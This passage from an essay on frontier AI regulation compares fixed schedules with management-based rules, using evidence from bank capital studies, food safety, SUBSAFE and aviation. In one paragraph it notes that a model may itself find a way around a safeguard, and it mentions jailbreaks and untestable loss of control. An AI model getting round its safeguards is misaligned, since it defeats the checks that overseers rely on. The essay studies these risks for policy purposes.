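| Frontier AI | No | No | No | Partly | Only for minor failures |

Regulators use fixed rules in every case, though only aircraft meet all five conditions. The other industries have something that compensates for the conditions they don't meet. Nuclear regulators have few accidents to learn from, but physics limits how much material can escape. Pesticides differ widely, but toxicologists have measured the differences. Frontier AI is in a worse position because regulators have neither a limit on the harm nor a record of it.

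Some of these classifications of AI are open to challenge. A defender of fixed schedules could argue that safeguards can bound the harm from particular routes. A cap on outgoing data, for example, limits how fast a thief can copy the weights. But a limit of 10,000 customers doesn't limit what one of them might do, and Touzet and colleagues argue that nobody can write a complete list of accidents for a system that people use in many fields and that may gain unexpected abilities.

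Leading models from the same year may resemble one another, since companies copy each other's methods. But o1-mini outperformed much larger models at coding, so training compute is a poor way to group models by danger. There have been small losses, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. A regulator can use that case to help write rules for test environments, but not to estimate how often models help people start pandemics.

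Compute is a fairly good trigger because cloud bills can confirm it, though developers can train just below a threshold. AI differs from the other cases in that the model itself may find a way around a safeguard, whereas a fire doesn't adapt to a 20-foot gap. Testers can check forecasts about jailbreaks by counting the successful ones, but Touzet and colleagues note that nobody can directly test for some catastrophes, such as loss of control, or knows which observable signs would predict them.

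### Equipment, results or plans

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of rule. A technology rule prescribes equipment or steps, such as keeping two sets of cables 20 feet apart. A performance rule prescribes a result, such as a maximum dose of radiation. A management rule, such as California's rule that AI developers must publish a framework, requires each firm to study its own hazards and plan for them.

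The best choice depends on how cheaply the regulator can measure the outcome and how similar the firms are:

| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ or their technology keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can measure the outcome cheaply | Technology or performance rules | Performance rules |
| The regulator can't measure it cheaply | Technology rules | Management rules |

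Food safety shows why a regulator might end up in the bottom right corner. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reliably reveal bacteria, and new processing methods were spreading quickly. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to find the points in production where they could control contamination, set limits there and keep records. Plants choose the limits, but the department can inspect the records and take samples.

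Frontier AI also belongs in that corner, which is a strong theoretical argument against a fixed schedule. However, Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm can work out how to reduce harm more easily than the government can. The company in the example has no testers, so it doesn't fit that assumption. They also warn that firms won't carry out costly plans unless the regulator finds a way to force them to. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but they don't have to follow the plans or let the public read them.

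The right kind of rule also depends on the safeguard. A technology rule suits weight security, which is much the same for every model, while a management rule suits filters better if the developer is competent.

A regulator can sometimes calculate an outcome from inputs instead of measuring it, as in Coglianese and Lazer's example of a plant's carbon dioxide emissions. A compute threshold relies on the same idea, with compute as the input. But burning a tonne of the same coal releases about as much carbon dioxide as it did ten years ago, whereas a given amount of compute now produces a much more capable model than it did then.

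### Which simple measure predicted bank failures

Economists have used the 2007–2008 financial crisis to compare crude and refined measures of bank capital. The crude measure, the leverage ratio, divides a bank's capital by its total assets, regardless of their risk. The refined measure divides capital by risk-weighted assets. A bank with $4 of capital and $100 of assets has a leverage ratio of 4%. If the risk weights count those assets as $40, its risk-weighted ratio is 10%.

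*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) tested how well each pre-crisis ratio predicted which banks would fail. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) and a study by Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) used other samples of large banks. *Predicting bank failures* (Yang) covered small banks as well as large ones. For the large banks, failure usually meant a government rescue.

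| Study | Banks | Failures | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane and Madouros, worldwide | About 100, each with over $100 billion in assets | 37 | Leverage ratio |
| Haldane and Madouros, United States | About 8,500, mostly small | 442 | Risk-weighted ratio |
| Aikman and colleagues | 116 large banks in 25 countries | 42 | Leverage ratio |
| Buckmann and colleagues | 76 large banks | Not given | Leverage ratio |
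| Yang | Large and small | 417 | Leverage ratio for large banks; both matter for small ones |

Among large banks, the leverage ratio separated those that failed from those that survived much better than the risk-weighted ratio did. Aikman and colleagues found that a leverage ratio cut-off of 4.15% would have flagged 74% of the banks that failed and 35% of those that survived, a gap of 39 percentage points. The best cut-off for the risk-weighted ratio produced a gap of about 22 points.

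Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations for the opposite result in the United States. Risk weights may work better for simple banks, or the leverage ratio may have lost its predictive value because American regulators already set a minimum for it, which gave banks a reason to buy riskier assets. Buckmann and colleagues found the same reversal among large banks. The risk-weighted ratio was the worse predictor everywhere except North America, where regulators limited leverage before the crisis. Other differences between the regions could explain this, but an AI regulator should still expect compute to become a worse guide to danger once developers' obligations depend on it.

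Using several measures gives some protection. Buckmann and colleagues also tried flagging a bank if it fell below any one of three thresholds, for leverage, risk-weighted capital and stable funding. The combination did no better than the leverage ratio alone when the aim was to catch fewer than 80% of failures, but it did best when the aim was higher. It also allowed a lower leverage threshold. To catch 85% of failures, the threshold was 4.15% in the combination, compared with 5% for the leverage ratio alone. These results give modest support for an AI schedule that uses spending as well as compute.

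These results are limited as evidence against internal models. Aikman and colleagues point out that banks in their sample still reported risk-weighted ratios using the fixed weights of Basel I, so the comparison is largely between a crude fixed schedule and an even cruder one.

A crude rule can also change what banks do. *The Leverage Ratio, Risk Taking and Bank Stability* (Grill, Lang and Smith) finds that banks bound by a leverage requirement take slightly more risk. In the paper's model and in data on EU banks, the extra capital more than offsets the added risk.

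### Fixed weights against simulated ratings

Aikman and colleagues ran a simulation to compare fixed weights with banks' own estimates. They rearranged records of corporate bond defaults from 1920 to 2011 in ten-year blocks to create 100 artificial histories, each 100,000 years long. A simulated bank estimated the default probability of each grade of loan from the previous five years of data and entered the estimates into the Basel II formula.

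Losses exceeded the bank's capital in about one year in 100, when they should have done so in one year in 1,000. After several quiet years the bank's estimates fell, so it had too little capital when defaults returned. With fixed weights, losses on the whole portfolio never exceeded capital. The fixed weights also required more capital, but the newer set, from Basel II, still did better than the bank's own estimates after Aikman and colleagues scaled it down to require the same average amount.

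For the riskiest grade of loans, losses exceeded capital in 30% of years under Basel I's fixed weights and 19% under the newer fixed weights, compared with 6% under the bank's own estimates. A rule-maker had put these loans in the same class as much safer ones, and the bank could not have corrected that by complying carefully.

Aikman and colleagues got good results from a mixture, in which the simulated bank used its own estimates but none could fall below half the historical default rate. Losses then exceeded capital only on the riskiest grade, and the bank generally needed less capital than under the newer fixed weights. Using about 20 years of data also brought the portfolio's failure rate down to the intended one in 1,000. However, the simulated bank was honest, so the results don't cover deliberate understatement of risk.

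### Why more detail can mean more error

Statisticians divide the error of a forecast into three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the method is off on average. Variance is how much its answers change from one sample of data to another. Noise is the error that no method can remove. A crude rule has more bias because it leaves out real differences, while a detailed model has more variance because it also fits accidents in the data.

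Suppose a regulator oversees ten groups of borrowers. In five groups 1% default each year, and in the other five 3% do, but the regulator doesn't know this. It has one year of data on 50 borrowers in each group. If it estimates each group's rate separately, its typical error is about 2 percentage points, because one extra default moves an estimate by 2 points. If it uses the average of all 500 borrowers for every group, the typical error is about 1.2 points, even though the average is wrong for every group. With 500 borrowers in each group, separate estimates are more accurate, with a typical error of about 0.6 points, compared with about 1 point for the average.

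Haldane and Madouros found this pattern in the records of American banks. They fitted a model with five measures of a bank's health to 100 randomly chosen banks, used it to predict failures among 4,279 others, and repeated this 10,000 times with different samples. On average, the model did worse than any one of its five measures alone, and worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. With 1,000 banks in the sample, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a single measure of liquidity.

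Frontier AI has had no catastrophes to learn from, so a risk model with dozens of guessed probabilities is likely to have a lot of variance. That is a reason to prefer a crude rule, but it doesn't make the crude rule right. In the example, the regulator's average came from 500 real borrowers. An AI regulator has no such average, so it can't tell how large its bias is. Even when a crude schedule is sensible, it can require too little, as Basel I did. Aikman and colleagues stress that Basel I left the banking system dangerously short of capital, although its simple weights performed well in their simulation.

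### Fixed guarantees in five industries

Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, which also include cybersecurity and submarine operations. These industries combine fixed requirements and probabilities in different proportions. An airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Finance relies mainly on probabilities, with stress tests as a backstop. In cybersecurity, a widely used score rates how severe a software flaw is and largely leaves out how likely anyone is to exploit it, while insurers want the risk estimated in money.

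The most revealing case is the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that a submarine's hull will stay watertight and that the crew can recover from flooding. It accepts only evidence that somebody can verify, such as a measurement or a test, which rules out estimates of probability. Engineers do use such estimates for new technology that has no record yet, such as lithium-ion batteries, but only to improve the design. The core certification still requires verified evidence, so this practice is consistent with using fixed rules when evidence is missing.

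Touzet and colleagues want fixed guarantees for the most severe AI risks, some of which they think must have zero probability. Other industries don't achieve that much. The take-off rule, for example, protects passengers from the loss of one engine but not two. Touzet and colleagues also doubt that AI developers can supply such guarantees yet. Engineers can test an aircraft part by part and predict its behaviour from physical laws, but developers can't do either with a trained model. They therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems.

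Their doubt applies to guarantees about how a model will behave. Developers can already guarantee other things, such as that two people approve every access to the weights. But the take-off rule requires a demonstration that the aircraft climbs, while a rule requiring a filter guarantees only that the filter is there. A fixed schedule for AI would consist mostly of rules like the filter rule, so its drafter would still have to estimate how much protection they provide.

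### Specific rules and general principles

Schuett and colleagues place requirements on a scale from general principles, such as "AI systems should be safe", to specific rules, such as a set testing procedure. Rules are cheaper to enforce and make clear what developers must do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The right point on the scale can vary by requirement.

"From Principles to Rules" bases its preference for starting with principles on seven assumptions, and accepts that more rules might be better if they are wrong. Four of the seven fit almost any developer: the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are new, companies' incentives differ from the public interest, and regulators lack expertise and information. The other three are that developers are best placed to improve safety practices, that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than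 they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. These three fit Anthropic or OpenAI much better than the company in the example. A company without testers is unlikely to invent better tests, has few practices for a regulator to judge, and can't easily work out what "safe" would require of it.

This suggests specific rules for developers that can't assess their models and more general ones for those that can. The regulator would need expertise for both. Schuett and colleagues want governments to build this expertise urgently so that officials can oversee how developers apply the principles. A regulator that writes a schedule needs the expertise even sooner, because it has to make the first estimate itself.
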